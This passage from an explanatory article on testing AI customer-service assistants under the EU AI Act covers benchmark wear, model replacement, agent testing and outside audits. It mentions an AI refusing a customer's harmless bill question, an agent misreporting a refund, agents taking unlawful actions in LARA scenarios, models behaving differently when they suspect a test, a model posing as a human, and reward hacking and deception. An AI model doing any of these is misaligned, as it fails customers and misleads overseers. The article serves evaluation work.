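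The weak tests affected the overall scores. Mistral-7B scored 0.72 overall, with 0.40 for robustness and safety and 0.99 for privacy and data governance. Without the privacy score, its average would have been 0.66. Guldimann and colleagues call the privacy and copyright benchmarks largely ineffective. They also say that, until there are compliance standards, they can't conclude from their scores whether a model complies with the Act.

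Starting from the law lets anyone compare models before knowing what they will be used for, and the internet provider could use such a comparison to choose one. But even a perfect disclosure score would not protect its customers if the provider instructed the model to pose as "Anna from support". A model with a low score might also be acceptable if the interface clearly identified it as a machine.

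### Benchmarks that wear out

*COMPL-AI*, the framework from ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, has changed since 2024. According to the project's software page, an update was in progress in March 2026. The developers were replacing benchmarks that had become too easy for the best models or whose questions might have leaked into training data. They also planned to cover the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and to add risks alongside the technical requirements.

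They warn against comparing scores from the old and new versions, even on the same benchmark. In some multiple-choice tests, for instance, the model now has to write out its answer, whereas the old version used the probabilities the model gave to the options. The page names 27 benchmarks, of which nine measure capabilities such as mathematics and programming and none cover privacy, copyright or watermarks.

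Leaked questions can raise a score without making the model any better. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of the questions in a benchmark, but its training data contained the answers to a fifth of them. If it remembers all of those, its score is

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.76$$

One of the capability benchmarks, AIME 2025, uses problems from an American mathematics competition. Anyone who trained a model after the competition could have included the published solutions in its training data, even by accident.

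A benchmark can also be too easy. If two models score 98 and 99 per cent and 2 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a buyer can learn very little from the difference. Old tests may not reflect how people behave. In June 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RealityTest, which examines whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Its questions are based on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech, so it is closer to customer service than a test built from 74 invented yes-or-no scenarios.

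The internet provider can avoid leaks by keeping its contract questions private. Its developers can still make the test less reliable by adjusting the assistant's instructions to those particular questions, so the final assessment needs new ones.

### A new model under an old application

An application can also change without its provider changing anything. If the model's developer replaces the model, the provider's website, documents and instructions stay the same, but the existing test results are for the previous version of the application.

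General-purpose models are replaced often. Google runs a benchmark of language models on Android Developers, its site for app programmers. On 8 July 2026 it added eight models, archived six and moved the benchmark to new testing software. It had archived another batch a month earlier. An archived model may still be on sale, but a company that looked up its model in June might have found a different list in July.

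Results for one model may also not hold for models derived from it. In February 2025, LatticeFlow AI tested two DeepSeek models built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and the two ranked lowest on the COMPL-AI leaderboard for cybersecurity. A good result for the original models would therefore have been a poor guide to how secure the DeepSeek models were.

Mock and colleagues recommend deciding during development which tests to repeat in operation, including after changes to the underlying model. The provider should compare individual answers as well as total scores. For example, the old and new models could both answer 970 of 1,000 questions correctly, with the new one correcting 20 old mistakes and making 20 new ones. If the new mistakes all concern notice periods, the assistant has become more dangerous even though its score hasn't changed.

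If the model's developer offers fixed versions, the provider can keep using the old version until it has tested the new one. Otherwise, the provider needs a way to switch the assistant off quickly. Some assessment results, such as those under the MISSION KI standard, become invalid after a substantial modification. These results are less dependable for applications built on general-purpose models, because another company modifies the model.

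### Assistants that act

The risks grow if the assistant can change contracts or pay refunds. Mock and colleagues explain that with plugins, the model writes a command, and the surrounding software recognises it, executes it and adds the result to the model's input. This makes the assistant an agent, which can plan its own steps.

Testing every path an agent could take is impossible. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, possible sequences for a single customer request. The tools may also belong to other companies, and Mock and colleagues point out that a developer cannot guarantee at launch how such external systems will behave later.

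Part of the solution is to limit what the agent can do. If ordinary software blocks every refund above €50, testers can check that rule without predicting the model's behaviour. For refunds within the limit, they can run the agent on copies of customer accounts and check whether the accounts end up as they should. Reading the agent's final message is not enough, because the agent might report a correct refund after paying the wrong customer.

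The law can also be a starting point for testing agents. LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents) tests models in scenarios based on the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. The scenarios cover unlawful manipulation, psychological profiling, misuse of personal data and failures of human oversight, the area where COMPL-AI set no requirement for models. According to SecurityBrief UK, researchers tested 12 models in 10 scenarios in 2026. The best model took an unlawful course of action in 46 per cent of cases and the worst in 93 per cent.

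The researchers chose situations in which an agent could break the law, so these figures don't measure how often it would do so in ordinary customer conversations. They still give the internet provider a reason to block certain actions instead of relying on the model to refuse. An assessor could take the LARA scenarios that fit the application, such as misuse of personal data, and rebuild them with the provider's tools and customer records.

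### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same in a test as in use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared the two for six models at OpenAI. In the tests, an agent working on a long task came across something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use.

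This is the opposite of the usual worry that a model will behave better when it notices a test. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the agent it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

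A bad result may therefore come partly from the model mistaking a harmless question for a test. For example, the internet provider's assistant might treat a customer's question about their own bill as a privacy test and refuse to answer. An assessor can't correct for this just by adding a few points, because with another model or test the error could make the result too high.

Tests that resemble real work should reduce the problem. The provider could use past customer conversations, with personal details removed, and later compare the results with a sample from live use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits in which people or systems look for bad behaviour. However, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible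 are weakening.

### What the model's developer has to supply

The developer of an application can test its answers, but needs the model's developer to explain how the model works and what it is meant for. The main European document on this is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the European AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes it as a set of practical measures that model providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

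The transparency chapter is the most useful for the internet provider. According to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, the Act requires model providers to document details including the tasks a model can perform, the types of system it can be built into, its acceptable uses and its technical characteristics. The intended readers include companies that build on the model. The internet provider could use this documentation for its AI profile and to check whether the model's developer permits its use in customer service. It would still have to measure for itself any false statements about its contracts.

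The provider can also take on legal duties if it changes what a system is for. According to the news site ActuIA, Article 25 of the AI Act can make a company that does this a kind of co-provider. If the internet provider started using its assistant to rank job applicants, for example, it would need a new risk analysis and might have to meet the duties for high-risk systems.

Labels for models are also appearing. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* gives 17 language models letter grades based on human rights principles, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. In its preliminary results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A with 81 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gets a B with 79. None of the four criteria covers whether a model repeats a notice period correctly, so the difference is of little use to a customer service department choosing between them.

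Outsiders have also begun to check model developers' own tests. In November 2026, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week project in which Transluce staff would work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a good score without doing what the developers intended). Companies that rent a model can't carry out such a review, but they could use its published findings to decide how much of the developer's evidence to accept and how much to test again.
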